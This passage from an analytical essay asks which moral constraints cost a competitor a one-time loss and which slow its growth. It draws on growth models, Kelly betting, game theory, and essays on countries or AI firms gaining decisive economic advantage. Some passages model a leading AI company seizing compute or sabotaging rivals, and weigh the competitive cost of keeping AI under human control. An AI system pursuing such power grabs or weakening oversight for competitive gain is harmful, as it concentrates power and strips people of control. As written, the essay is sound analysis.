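In their second model, the frontier T grows at rate g, and a follower's technology A improves in proportion to its distance from the frontier:

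dA/dt = φ·(T − A)

The adoption speed φ is higher for a better-educated follower. A follower close to the frontier has little to copy, so it improves slowly and falls further behind. As the gap widens, it has more to copy and speeds up. The ratio of the follower's level A to the frontier's level T is stable when both grow at the frontier's rate g. At that point g·A = φ·(T − A), so A/T = φ/(φ + g). If a follower closes 5 percent of the gap each year and the frontier grows at 2 percent, the follower settles at 71 percent of the frontier's level and also grows at 2 percent.

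In the model, a follower that starts level with the frontier never falls below 71 percent of it, but someone watching only the early years could easily mistake the follower's loss for a rate loss. Over the first ten years it grows by about 0.4 percent a year while the frontier grows by 2 percent, which leaves it at 86 percent of the frontier. If that difference in growth rates lasted a century, the follower would finish at 21 percent.

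The protection depends on the follower's access to the leader's methods. A scrupulous follower can't copy a method that its own rules forbid, however well it understands the method. A group at the frontier has no leader to copy, so it gains nothing. A follower also ends up further behind when the frontier grows faster. If g rises from 2 to 20 percent while φ stays at 5 percent, the follower's position drops from 71 percent of the frontier to 20 percent. Under increasing returns, g keeps rising, so the relative position of a follower that copies at a fixed speed would keep falling.

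Forethought regards copying as the strongest objection to its argument. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting techniques that already existed, and a leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its discoveries to itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets might become easier to keep, because if AI systems did the sensitive work, no human employee would know enough to leak it.

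Copying can also be too weak to stop a lead from growing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two rival blocs that differ in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Each gap tends to close as the follower imitates the leader. But better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI, so each gap also widens the other. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow if the product of the two rates at which they widen each other exceeds the product of the two rates at which they close. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year in isolation, but also adds to the other at 10 percent of its own size per year, both eventually shrink by 10 percent a year. At 30 percent, both eventually grow by 10 percent a year, even though the follower is copying as fast as before.

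Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, and the gaps closed in about a fifth of them. Lengthening the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed that fraction, but it made the other outcomes more extreme. Where capital adjusted quickly, the leader became a hundred times richer within 20 years in 62 percent of runs, up from 46 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. The more useful result is that the follower's ability to recover depended more on the strength of the feedback than on the size of the initial advantage.

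### Finding out which law applies

One test is to compare growth rates across competitors of different sizes that reinvest at the same rate. In the equation, the growth rate is s·x^(a−1). Doubling an agent's size should cut its growth rate by 29 percent if a is 0.5, leave it unchanged if a is 1, and double it if a is 2. But a large competitor may have become large because it was better run, which would make returns look higher than they are.

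A cleaner test is to follow competitors after a one-time setback. The gap between them should close under diminishing returns, persist under constant returns and widen under increasing returns. Kocherlakota and Yi (1996), in *A Simple Time Series Test of Endogenous vs. Exogenous Growth Models*, ran a similar test on American data. A temporary policy change can leave national output permanently higher or lower if policy influences the long-run growth rate, but should affect output only temporarily if it doesn't. They examined seven policy variables and found support for models in which public structures affect growth.

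A third test is whether lasting changes in investment change the growth rate, and the evidence conflicts. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Jones observed that American growth rates show no large persistent changes. If investment or research permanently affected the growth rate, those inputs should have been equally steady, or their changes should have cancelled out. He concluded that the data contradict many such models, especially those based on research. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* replied that Jones's evidence on investment came from 15 rich countries after the Second World War. In data going back to the nineteenth century, investment rates and growth rates move together. *Is there endogenous long-run growth?*, which uses up to 100 years of American data and 160 years of British data, also usually rejects the view that policy has no permanent effect on growth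 when the test includes both taxes and public capital.

Neither side has settled the matter. Investment and growth can move together because fast growth makes investment attractive, and a level effect that takes decades to arrive looks like a growth effect in the meantime. One of Jones's own findings is also awkward for his position. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) found that American income per person stayed close to a constant growth trend while research effort and schooling rose, but growth should have sped up for a time even if those inputs had only level effects.

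National statistics are only a rough guide to a contest between two firms or two armies. The gap between the actual competitors is more informative, as are the forces acting on it, such as how soon the follower adopts the leader's methods and how much of its extra income the leader invests in further capacity. Sytsma recommends tracking these feedbacks because a follower that responds while the gap is small has a much better chance of closing it. They need to be checked repeatedly because they can change. A firm may enjoy increasing returns while it spreads the cost of its first product over more customers, then face diminishing returns once most people who want the product have bought it.

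## Which forbidden strategies cost levels and which cost rates

A moral constraint can change two numbers in the odds formula: c (the fraction of resources lost once) and δ (the growth-rate gap). Which of them it changes depends on whether the chance to use the forbidden strategy recurs, whether the gain grows with the size of the agent using it, and whether a rival would reinvest the gain or only consume it.

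A rule causes a rate loss when the gain it forbids would recur, grow with size and be reinvested. If the chance comes only once, the rule causes a level loss. If the rival consumes the gain, relative size doesn't change. Suppose two shipping firms of equal size grow at 5 percent a year, and one also smuggles. If its owner spends the proceeds on parties, the fleets stay equal. If he buys ships, the honest firm falls behind, and how far depends on whether a larger fleet can smuggle more.

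### Why a flat yearly cost is a level loss

The second question is the easiest to overlook, because a cost that returns every year looks like a rate loss. Suppose the honest firm owns 100 units and spends 1 unit a year on a compliance officer, whom its rival does without. If the cost stays the same as the firm grows, then

dx/dt = g·x − k

where g is the growth rate and k is the yearly cost. The solution is

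x(t) = (x(0) − k/g)·e^(gt) + k/g

The firm grows almost as if it had lost k/g on the first day and nothing afterwards. If the officer costs 1 unit a year and the growth rate is 5 percent, k/g is 20. Starting with 100 units, the firm could put 20 in a fund that earns 5 percent, pay the officer from the interest forever, and let the other 80 grow at the full rate. The fund never grows, so in time it becomes a negligible part of the firm, which ends up with 80 percent of its rival's resources. Forgoing a fixed gain works the same way, since a rival that makes 1 unit a year from smuggling grows as if it had started with 20 more.

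For the first few years, the flat cost is hard to tell from a one-point growth-rate gap. Either one cuts a 100-unit firm's first-year growth from 5 percent to 4 percent. After ten years, the firm is 92 percent of its rival's size under the flat cost and 90 percent under the growth-rate gap. After a century, the figures are 80 and 37 percent.

Flat costs fall hardest on small agents, so a rule that barely affects an established competitor can bankrupt a new one. A firm with 1,000 units loses only 2 percent of its relative size to the compliance officer. A firm with 20 units spends all its growth on him and never gets bigger, and a firm with 15 goes bankrupt in about 28 years.

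Few costs stay flat for a century. The officer's salary, for example, will probably rise with everyone else's. If a cost starts at k and rises at a rate h below g, the equivalent one-time loss is k/(g − h). A cost that starts at 1 unit and rises 3 percent a year equals losing 50 units once. If it rises at the full 5 percent, no one-time loss is large enough to match it. The firm with 100 units then loses one percentage point of its original relative size every year and has nothing left after a century. That is worse than a cost set at 1 percent of the firm's own resources, because that cost shrinks along with the firm.

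All of these results come from discounting each forgone gain at the common growth rate, so a gain of fixed size matters less the later it is forgone. For a firm, forgoing ten units in fifty years is equivalent to forgoing 0.8 of a unit today, because both competitors will be twelve times larger by then.

### Theft, lies and forced labour

The following table applies the three questions to eight strategies that a scrupulous agent might refuse. It assumes that growth is proportional to size.

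| Strategy the agent refuses | Does the gain recur? | Does it grow with size? | Would a rival reinvest it? | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing a rival's assets once | No | No | Yes | Level |
| Breaking a promise in the final round | No | No | No, growth is over | Level |
| Routinely deceiving customers | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rate |
| Using coerced or suffering workers | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rate |
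| Making threats | If the victim keeps paying | With the victim's size | Yes | Level, sometimes nearly total |
| Using risky technologies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rate, sometimes total |
| Leaving values free to drift | Yes | Partly | Yes | Level or rate |
| Forbidden uses of resources already acquired | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | None |

If a firm with 100 units seizes 20 from another firm with 100, the two end up with 120 and 80. The victim's odds fall from 1 to 0.67, compared with 0.8 if the 20 units had been destroyed. If the stolen assets earn the same 5 percent under their new owner, this ratio stays at 0.67.

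Only part of the damage comes from the victim's moral constraints. Nozick's strict rule allows the victim to defend its property by force, so being robbed is mostly a failure of defence. The rule deprives the victim of what it could have gained by committing the robbery itself. But losses from regular theft compound. A thief that takes 1 percent of the other firm's resources every year reduces that firm's share of the total from 50 to 18 percent in a century, whereas a one-point growth-rate gap without theft would leave it with 27 percent.

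The honest side usually loses even less when the other side breaks a promise in the final round. Suppose two partners agree to divide a business equally and then retire. If one takes 60 of the 100 units on the last day, the other gets 40 instead of 50, and neither can invest the money in further growth. But a firm may enter hundreds of partnerships, each with its own last day. If it enters more of them as it grows, keeping its word each time becomes a rate loss, at least where cheating doesn't scare off future partners.

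Deceiving customers adds a little profit to each sale, so the gain grows with the firm. Suppose two firms earn 10 percent a year on their capital and reinvest half, so both grow at 5 percent. One begins to exaggerate on its labels and earns 11 percent. If it still reinvests half, it grows at 5.5 percent, and the honest firm's size relative to its rival halves in about 139 years. If the exaggerating firm's owners take the whole extra point as dividends, the two firms keep growing at the same rate. A lie that works only once, such as a false claim that wins customers at a product's launch, gives the liar a one-time gain in level without raising its growth rate.

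The gain from coerced workers also grows with the size of the workforce, and a modest saving on wages can change a firm's growth a lot. Suppose a firm with 100 units of capital sells 100 units of goods a year, pays 60 in wages and 35 for materials, and reinvests the remaining 5. If forced labour cuts the wage bill by a twentieth, the firm can reinvest 8 units and grow at 8 percent. An honest competitor still growing at 5 percent falls to half its initial size relative to that firm in 23 years. A given saving changes growth more when the profit margin is thinner. But coercion also requires guards and makes people work less willingly, and where these losses exceed the saving, a firm gives up nothing by refusing to use it.

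The victims of this strategy need not be human. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values could still reach a very good future, mentions that self-interest might lead people to create digital servants with bad lives. If owners could copy such servants cheaply, the gain would grow with size as readily as any other gain. An agent that adopted the strategy to keep up would fill its own territory with the suffering it objects to. So even an agent that cares only about results and has no rule against coercion might do better to accept slower growth.

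Using forced labour on a single project, such as a canal, would normally produce a level advantage, but it produces a rate advantage if every other trader then has to use the canal.

### Seizing a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an asset that other competitors need in order to grow. Suppose one of two equal firms steals the only harbour on the coast, which makes up 5 of its rival's 100 units. The victim immediately suffers a level loss of 5 percent. The thief also charges for every shipment, which takes a fifth of the victim's returns and cuts its growth from 5 percent to 4. After a century, the lost units alone would leave the victim at 95 percent of its original relative size, while the toll alone would leave it at 37 percent, not counting what the thief earns from the toll.

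The price of the harbour already includes the value of a flat toll. At a 5 percent discount rate, 1 unit a year forever is worth 20 units, the same as the compliance officer costs. But a toll that takes a fixed fraction of a trade growing at 5 percent a year also grows at 5 percent, so its total value is infinite to an owner who discounts at that rate. Real buyers set a finite price because they discount the future more heavily or expect the trade to end, which makes their price a poor guide for anyone competing over a very long time.

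Forethought considers how a single company might gain such a position. A company that briefly led in AI could buy most of the world's computing power, lobby for favorable regulations, or sabotage its rivals. The computing power would then help it keep its lead, but it would still need factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so a company with $1 trillion would have to double its stock every month for nine months to overtake everyone else. According to the essay, such fast doubling is unlikely immediately after AI can do all human work, though a later note calls it more plausible if AI has first greatly improved AI software.

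A country can also accept a level loss in exchange for a rate advantage. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country that produces more than half the world's output suddenly stops trading, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level because no country can make everything it needs. The country still produces more than half the total, so if larger economies grow faster, it then outgrows the rest. Refusing to sell new technology works similarly, since the country gives up income now but prevents others from catching up by copying. Neither move involves theft or violence, so a constraint would have to be quite broad to forbid either one.

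Unclaimed resources can be a bottleneck that changes countries' shares, or they can merely preserve existing shares. If every country claims space in proportion to its output, a country with 60 percent of output gets 60 percent of space, and the shares stay the same but become harder to overturn. Forethought leaves open whether the same country could take more than 90 percent by moving first. If it took exactly 90 percent, the ratio of its share to everyone else's would rise from 1.5 to 9.

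Such a grab happens once, but it could decide who controls nearly all resources, because so little of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that refused on principle to take part would end up with a negligible share, even if its assets on earth kept growing as fast as anyone's. In the odds formula, c would be close to 1. A war or an election that gives the winner permanent control has the same effect, because a loser left with nothing can't recover through faster growth.

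### Threats

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, starts with a case in which Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars. Alice can pay 500 dollars to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands 1,000 dollars for not pressing it. If Bob pays, she has 11,000 dollars and he has 9,000. This is a level advantage, which Bob would forgo if he had the only button and a rule against using it for extortion.

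As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, paying encourages others to threaten Bob too, so giving in may cost him far more than the sum demanded. If someone demands a tenth of his wealth every year and he always pays, a one-time level loss becomes a rate loss, and wealth that would have grown 5 percent a year shrinks instead.

The demand in this example is small compared with what Alice owns, but a threat can demand much more. Suppose that a minority with 1 percent of the world's resources demands an even split. If the threat works, the ratio of the majority's resources to the minority's falls from 99 to 1. A growth-rate gap of one percentage point would take about 460 years to do the same damage. The minority's leverage depends on how much it can destroy, which may have little to do with how much it owns.

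The majority could not copy this extortion strategy even if it had no scruples. In Taylor's proof, all 99 majority groups play as the minority does. If all hundred groups demanded half of everything, their demands would add up to fifty times the total. Extortion works only while most others refrain from it or give in. A moral rule against threats is therefore only part of the reason a large, well-meaning group does badly in this contest.

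The group can still make threats expensive to carry out. In the same example, Bob gets a button of his own that destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs her 2,500 dollars instead of 500, and she was hoping to gain only 1,000. The essay distinguishes this retaliation from extortion by what each person would have done by default. Bob harms Alice only if she harms him first. A rule against extortion leaves him free to retaliate, but a rule against harming bystanders may not if his button also ruins her employees, in which case potential extortionists will see that he has no credible reply.

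Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat, though it says it has not looked deeply into the question. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Bob would be vulnerable to this even if he were willing to make threats himself, because caring about more things gives others more to threaten. This cost therefore comes from a person's goals, whatever side constraints they have.

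### Recklessness

How much a competitor loses by refusing a risky technology depends on who suffers when the technology fails. This holds even if the technology makes its users grow faster, which makes refusing it look like a simple rate loss.

Suppose a technology raises growth from 5 to 6 percent a year but has a 0.5 percent chance each year of destroying its user. A single rival that uses it has a 39 percent chance of being destroyed within a century. If it survives, it ends up 2.7 times as large as a cautious agent that started at the same size. Now suppose a hundred small rivals use the technology, fail independently, and together start equal in size to a cautious group. After a century, about 61 of them survive and together own 1.65 times as much as the cautious group. The failures cancel half of the growth advantage, so the rivals as a group grow about half a percentage point faster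 per year than the cautious group.

With only a hundred such rivals, the last would fail after about a thousand years on average. The cautious group would then have everything, much as traders with correct beliefs outlast even the luckiest noise traders in Blume and Easley's models. But if expansion ends after three or four centuries, the surviving gamblers will probably be far ahead of the cautious group.

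If an accident with the technology would destroy everyone, the cautious agent shares its rival's risk and gets none of the growth. In every future in which anyone survives, the rival has grown faster. The cautious majority can match that growth only by using the technology too, which can make catastrophe likely. If each group that uses it has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the world has a 99 percent chance of surviving when one group uses it and a 37 percent chance when all hundred do.

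A reckless agent can also win without an accident, because others would rather let it win than race against it. Suppose two competitors are racing for permanent control. If both press on, there is a 20 percent chance that they destroy everything, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The reckless competitor values only its own victory, so it always presses on. The cautious one values its own victory at 10, its rival's at 8 and destruction at 0. Pressing on is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 to it and withdrawing is worth 8, so it withdraws. The cautious competitor permanently loses control in one decision, although neither side used any forbidden means. A side constraint against endangering bystanders would make it withdraw even if it valued its own victory far more.

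### Guarding one's values and limiting one's spending

Value drift is a gradual change in the aims of an agent or its successors. A charity, for example, may move away from its founder's purpose as one director replaces another. Preventing this takes resources, and a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can save those resources.

Some safeguards, such as a written charter and a court to interpret it, cost about the same for a large organization as for a small one, so they are a level loss. Vetting every new manager or branch costs more as the organization grows, so it is a rate loss. The size of that loss depends on whether the vetting budget is a share of returns or of total resources. If the agent spends 1 percent of its yearly returns on vetting, it grows at 4.95 percent instead of 5, and its relative size takes almost 1,400 years to halve. If it spends 1 percent of its total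 resources each year, it grows at 4 percent, and its relative size halves in 69 years.

Going without safeguards also sets back an organization's original aims. If 1 percent of its resources passes to people with other aims every year, the resources serving the original aims grow about one percentage point more slowly, even though the organization as a whole grows as fast as its rivals. Spending half a percent of resources a year to stop this drift would halve the loss.

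A dispute under Christiano's post concerns a similar loss, from keeping control over an AI. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will repeat the user's mistakes and so compete badly over the long run. Christiano replied that he had in mind requests like making money while ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than an order to start a car company. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings described much narrower preferences. An owner who has to approve every decision delays more of them as the business expands, which probably lowers its growth rate. If he instead gives one broad instruction and then checks only that he is still in charge, he might lose something closer to a flat amount.

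Rules about how to use resources after acquiring them normally don't reduce a competitor's relative size. Someone who refuses to spend her fortune on bullfights can invest it exactly as a bullfighting enthusiast would and end up with just as much to spend on something else. But if the forbidden use would have earned a return, the rule can lower growth every year. A ban on lending at interest can do this because it rules out an investment, even though it looks like a rule about spending.

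Such rules can also prevent bargains. Forethought describes a possible deal in which people with ordinary values take the Milky Way and a utilitarian minority takes every other reachable galaxy, so that both get nearly everything they want. Someone who refuses the deal because she objects to the other side's plans gives up a gain. Since the galaxies are divided only once, her loss is a level loss, though perhaps a very large one.

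### Separating the costs of a single rule

Real rules rarely fit one row of the table. A firm that adopts an honesty code may have to withdraw a misleading product, hire a compliance officer and accept a slightly lower margin on everything it sells. One might object that sorting such a rule into level losses and rate losses is artificial. But nobody has to sort the whole rule, because its costs can go into the same formula separately:

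odds(t) ≈ odds(0) × (1 − c − k/((g − δ)·x(0))) × e^(−δt)

Here c is the fraction lost at the start, k is the flat yearly cost and δ is the loss of growth that scales with size. The approximation is good once the firm has grown for a few decades, provided the term in the large brackets is positive.

Suppose the firm has 100 units and its rival grows at 5 percent. Withdrawing the product costs 5 units, the officer costs 1 unit a year, and the lower margin reduces growth by 0.2 percentage points. The firm then grows at 4.8 percent, so the officer is equivalent to a one-time loss of 20.8 units, and the number in the large brackets is 0.742. The firm is 61 percent of its rival's size after a century and 27 percent after five centuries. The lower margin is the smallest of the three costs in the first year, at a fifth of the officer's salary, but after about 150 years it has reduced the firm's relative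 size more than the other two combined.

Growth records can help to separate these costs. Dell, Jones and Olken (2012), in *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth*, needed to know whether a hot year merely lowers a country's output for that year or also sets back its later growth. In their model, growth in a given year equals

normal growth + (β + γ)·(this year's temperature) − β·(last year's temperature)

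where β is the effect on the level of output and γ the effect on the growth of productivity. When the temperature returns to normal, the last term reverses the β effect, as when the next harvest recovers. The γ effect does not reverse, because a country that failed to innovate in one year stays behind.

The equation can also describe a moral rule if we replace temperature with a variable that is 1 while the rule is in force and 0 otherwise. Growth then changes by β + γ in the year the firm adopts the rule and by γ in every later year. If the firm falls 11 points short of its usual growth in the first year and half a point short each year after, the one-time cost is 10.5 points, or about a tenth of its size, and the recurring cost is half a point. A flat cost appears as a yearly shortfall that fades as the firm grows. The meaning of "level" is narrower in the paper than in the odds formula,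 since it refers to output that recovers when the cause ends. A firm that drops its honesty code may recover its old sales, but not what it would have built with the lost profits.

Estimating the recurring part takes a great deal of data. Dell and colleagues used about fifty years of records from 125 countries and estimated that one extra degree in a single year lowered growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points. When they also included the effects over the next ten years, the total stayed near one point, which suggests a lasting setback. But the margin of error grew by more than half, and in one of their two ten-year estimates they could no longer rule out a total of zero.

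A single firm has much less data. If its yearly growth varies randomly by about 5 percentage points around its average, it would need some 2,500 years of records to distinguish a 0.2-point gap from zero. By then, the gap would have reduced the firm to less than 1 percent of its original relative size. To find out early whether a scruple is slowing its growth, a firm has to ask how the forbidden strategy makes money and whether a larger firm would make more from it.

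## When breaking the rule does not raise growth

A forbidden strategy can earn money every year, and earn more for a larger firm, without making the firm grow faster. Its risks may cancel the gain, or other people may shun or punish the firm for using it. The growth-rate gap δ is what remains after these effects, and it can be negative.

### Why average returns mislead

A risky bet can have a high average return and still shrink an agent's wealth over time, like the earlier bet that either doubled the stake or cut it to 40 percent. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what this means in the long run for a gambler who receives tips over a private wire. Suppose the bets pay even money and the tips are right 60 percent of the time. If the gambler stakes everything on every tip, he maximizes his average winnings, but the first wrong tip ruins him, and sooner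 or later one will come. If he always stakes the same fraction ℓ of his capital, it grows in the long run at a rate per bet of

G = 0.6·ln(1 + ℓ) + 0.4·ln(1 − ℓ)

The bettor's capital grows fastest in the long run, at about 2 percent a bet, when he stakes a fifth of it each time. If he stakes two fifths, his average return doubles from 4 to 8 percent a bet, but his capital slowly shrinks.

Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his capital because the logarithms of successive returns add up, so the law of large numbers applies to their sum. This reason holds however much he values money. In an endless game, he eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should instead choose the bet with the highest expected return. Risk slows growth only for agents that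 reinvest their gains, and those are the agents a scrupulous competitor has to worry about.

When yearly returns vary moderately, the long-run growth rate is roughly the mean return minus half the variance, a formula that Chan (2006) recommends to traders who want to maximize long-run wealth. Suppose a ruthless agent has a mean return of 8 percent a year with a volatility (standard deviation) of 30 percent. Half the variance is 4.5 points, so the agent grows at 3.5 percent. A scrupulous agent with a mean return of 6 percent and a volatility of 15 percent loses only 1.1 points and grows at about 4.9 percent.

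After a century, the ruthless agent's average wealth over all possible histories is 7.4 times the scrupulous agent's, because a few histories make it extremely rich. In the median history, it has about a quarter as much as the scrupulous agent. A rival might still prefer the gamble. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson criticized growth maximization. Ziemba (2016) discusses his objections and lists very large bets on favourable short-term opportunities among the strategy's bad properties.

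The scrupulous agent's advantage also takes a long time to show. If the two agents' returns are independent, the ruthless one still has about a 34 percent chance of being ahead after a century and a 10 percent chance after a thousand years.

### Moderate ruthlessness and indivisible risks

The comparison favors the scrupulous agent in one respect, because it assumes that the ruthless agent puts everything into the forbidden strategy, when it could use the permitted one as well. If the two strategies' returns are independent, the ruthless agent grows fastest, at 5.7 percent a year, with about 38 percent of its resources in the forbidden strategy. The scrupulous agent then grows more slowly again, by 0.8 percentage points a year. Pooling helps ruthless agents even more. If a hundred of them had independent returns and shared their gains and losses every year, their joint volatility would be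 3 percent and they would grow at almost 8 percent.

Volatility alone is therefore weak protection against a sensible rival. A risk that the rival can't divide protects much better. A firm that commits fraud in one department may lose all its departments when the fraud comes out. If a disaster has a yearly chance p and destroys a fraction L of the firm's resources, long-run growth falls by −p·ln(1 − L). The table sets p at 2 percent.

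| Resources lost in a disaster | Fall in average return | Fall in long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 99% | 2.0 points | 9.2 points |

A fraud that adds 3 points of growth in ordinary years looks profitable on average, even if it carries a 2 percent yearly chance of losing 90 percent of the firm. In the long run, it slows the firm's growth by 1.6 points. But the firm has an even chance of going 34 years without such a loss, and by then it would be 2.8 times as large as an honest competitor that started at the same size. If the competition ended then, or if the firm could use its lead to seize something permanent, the fraud would probably have paid.

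Some agents profit from their willingness to take a risk without ever taking it, as the reckless competitor did when its cautious rival withdrew from the race. In Wei Dai's game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, the cautious player loses even though it moves first. It can press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose, or it can leave the button to a rival that is sure to press it. It minds a shared defeat much more than the rival's victory, so it surrenders at once. The rival wins everything without risking ruin or incurring any penalty for volatility.

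### Being worth trusting

A rule-breaker can also grow more slowly because others refuse to deal with it. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this possibility. He argued that agents who care only about their own goals, whatever those are, do better if they become constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer will give up an individual gain to do its part in a joint plan, provided the plan is close enough to what everyone would have agreed to in rational bargaining. It does better because cooperation brings large gains, and perceptive partners cooperate only with agents who will keep their side. Gauthier concluded that since it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when cheating would bring more.

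Suppose a firm grows at 4 percent alone, at 6 percent in honest partnerships, and at 8 percent when it cheats partners who trust it. If partners recognize and avoid cheats a fraction d of the time, a cheat grows at 8 − 4d percent on average. Honest firms then grow faster than cheats if partners recognize cheats more than half the time. If partners also wrongly avoid honest firms a fifth of the time, honest growth falls to 5.6 percent, and partners have to recognize cheats more than 60 percent of the time for honest firms to grow faster.

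Whether breaking the rule raises growth therefore depends on how well agents can read one another's intentions. Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning that others can see their real dispositions well enough to give them an incentive to behave well. Joe Carlsmith, a critic of the theory, replies that this varies with the people involved. A shrewd neighbour can make a clumsy con artist behave well, but not a skilled one. Long competition probably makes cheats harder to detect, because those that partners recognize stop growing, leaving those they can't recognize.

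Carlsmith also doubts that acting on a disposition is sensible just because acquiring it was. An eccentric might pay you ten million dollars to spend four hours disposed to tear out some of your hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" Accepting would be sensible, but once you have the money, tearing out your hair seems not to be. Gauthier asks for even more, since he wants people to keep a bargain they never made, and Carlsmith finds no good reason why that imaginary bargain should bind them.

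A firm can earn trust honestly and then exploit it. Someone with a side constraint against cheating refuses to cheat even when it would be profitable, which makes them a safer partner than Gauthier's calculating agent, who will keep looking for ways to get the benefits of trust while doing less to deserve it. This gives the constrained person a commercial advantage, as long as partners can tell the two apart.

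Carlsmith's most serious objection concerns people with little to offer. Two men, Big and Little, can each produce either one happy day for himself or two for the other. If they cooperate, each gets two. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive, and if Big is an egoist, he should do it according to Gauthier's theory. The less Little can contribute, the less Big needs to get from burning him, so if Little could give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2.

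I think this objection limits the trust argument more than the problem of detection does. Animals, future people and the very poor can't withdraw valuable cooperation from a firm that harms them, so a firm gains nothing from them by refusing to harm them. It may still gain if its partners care about the victims, or if they see its treatment of the weak as a sign of how it will treat the partners themselves. Otherwise nothing offsets the reduction in its growth rate. Exploiting powerless workers may not slow a supplier's growth the way cheating powerful customers probably would.

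The argument similarly fails to rule out threats. Gauthier excluded them from his account of bargaining partly because carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it. Carlsmith points out that Gauthier's agents can bind themselves to keep promises against their own interest, so it would be odd if they couldn't bind themselves to carry out threats too. Gauthier's better reason is that everyone might gain from a mutual commitment not to threaten, but an agent that expects to win most exchanges of threats has little reason to make that commitment.

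### What competition does to an ethical supplier

Many people believe that firms in a competitive market can't afford scruples, because if one firm refuses to pay a bribe or sell a harmful product, another will do it. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, prove that fiercer competition need not make suppliers behave any worse. Each supplier in their model chooses a price and a level of ethical behaviour a, and its best choice of a satisfies

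α·W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Each term is the effect, per unit sold, of the supplier behaving slightly more ethically. W′ is the moral benefit, and α is the weight the supplier gives to ethics relative to profit. On the right, c′ is the added production cost and φ′ is the price cut needed to keep customers who prefer the less ethical product. The equation has no term for how easily customers switch to competitors, so the intensity of competition makes no difference.

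When competition is stronger, a supplier that follows a moral constraint loses more customers, but margins are also thinner, so it loses less profit on each one. These two effects cancel exactly if prices are free to adjust, the cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output, and the supplier cares about harm in proportion to how much it sells.

Suppose a toy maker makes a profit of 10 pounds on each toy, partly because of a misleading label. With an honest label, it would have to charge 3 pounds less to keep its customers, but it values honesty at 4 pounds a toy, so it changes the label whether it sells a hundred toys or a million. But if competition has already cut its margin to 2 pounds, an honest label would make it lose a pound on every toy, which no firm can do for long.

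Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for highly ethical suppliers. When competition is intense enough, such a supplier would lose money under its preferred policy, so its price can no longer adjust. If customers favour the less ethical product, the supplier then imitates its less ethical competitors. Not-for-profits have the same difficulty because they must match revenue to cost. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shelter these organizations from for-profit competitors than weaken competition throughout the economy. The result also fails when prices are regulated, as with taxi fares. With a fixed fare, more competition makes drivers behave worse if passengers like the bad behaviour, and better if they dislike it.

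The irrelevance result is reassuring about how firms behave, but much less so about how large the ethical ones will become. In the basic model, suppliers choose once and do not reinvest their profits in new capacity. The toy maker with the honest label earns 7 pounds a toy, and an otherwise identical rival without scruples earns 10. If selling one toy a year takes 100 pounds of capital and both firms reinvest all their profits, they grow at 7 and 10 percent a year. Competition has not changed the honest firm's conduct, but in about 25 years the firm falls to half its original size relative to the rival.

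The honest firm's workers and investors can reduce its loss if they share its scruples. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, they may accept lower wages or returns to be part of a more ethical firm. If they gave up 3 pounds a toy between them, the honest firm would grow as fast as its rival. But the investors' own wealth would grow more slowly, so a scrupulous group that finances its own firms this way only moves the loss from one member to another. Customers from outside the group who pay extra for honest goods do reduce the group's loss.

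A supplier with a strict side constraint also differs from the suppliers in the proof, who weigh harm against profit. It will not bring back the misleading label however far its margin falls, so it will close in conditions where a firm with weaker scruples would have brought the label back.

### When a majority enforces the rule

Christiano proposed collective action to offset the competitive disadvantage of moral scruples. A majority that won't copy a minority's methods can still stop the minority from using them, or tax away the proceeds.

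Sometimes the minority will agree to a limit that binds everyone. If every firm in a trade pays bribes, the bribes may largely cancel out, and all the firms would be better off if none were allowed to pay them. Carlsmith distinguishes such cases, where competition hurts all the competitors, from cases where one side is better off competing. He describes values that prize growth and consumption for their own sake as "locust-like". An agent with such values has no reason to accept a limit on growth, so the majority would have to impose it.

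Suppose the majority catches a rule-breaker with probability d each year and takes a fraction F of its resources when it does. The punishment slows the rule-breaker's growth as any other disaster would, so enforcement removes the growth-rate gap if

−d·ln(1 − F) ≥ δ + e

Here δ is the growth advantage from breaking the rule, and e is the growth the majority gives up to pay for enforcement. If δ is one percentage point and enforcement is free, a fine of 1 percent of the rule-breaker's resources is enough when the majority catches the rule-breaker every year. The fine has to be 9.5 percent if the majority catches the rule-breaker one year in ten, and 63 percent if it does so one year in a hundred. At one year in a thousand, the fine has to be more than 99.99 percent, which is a severe punishment for the innocent people the majority will sometimes convict.

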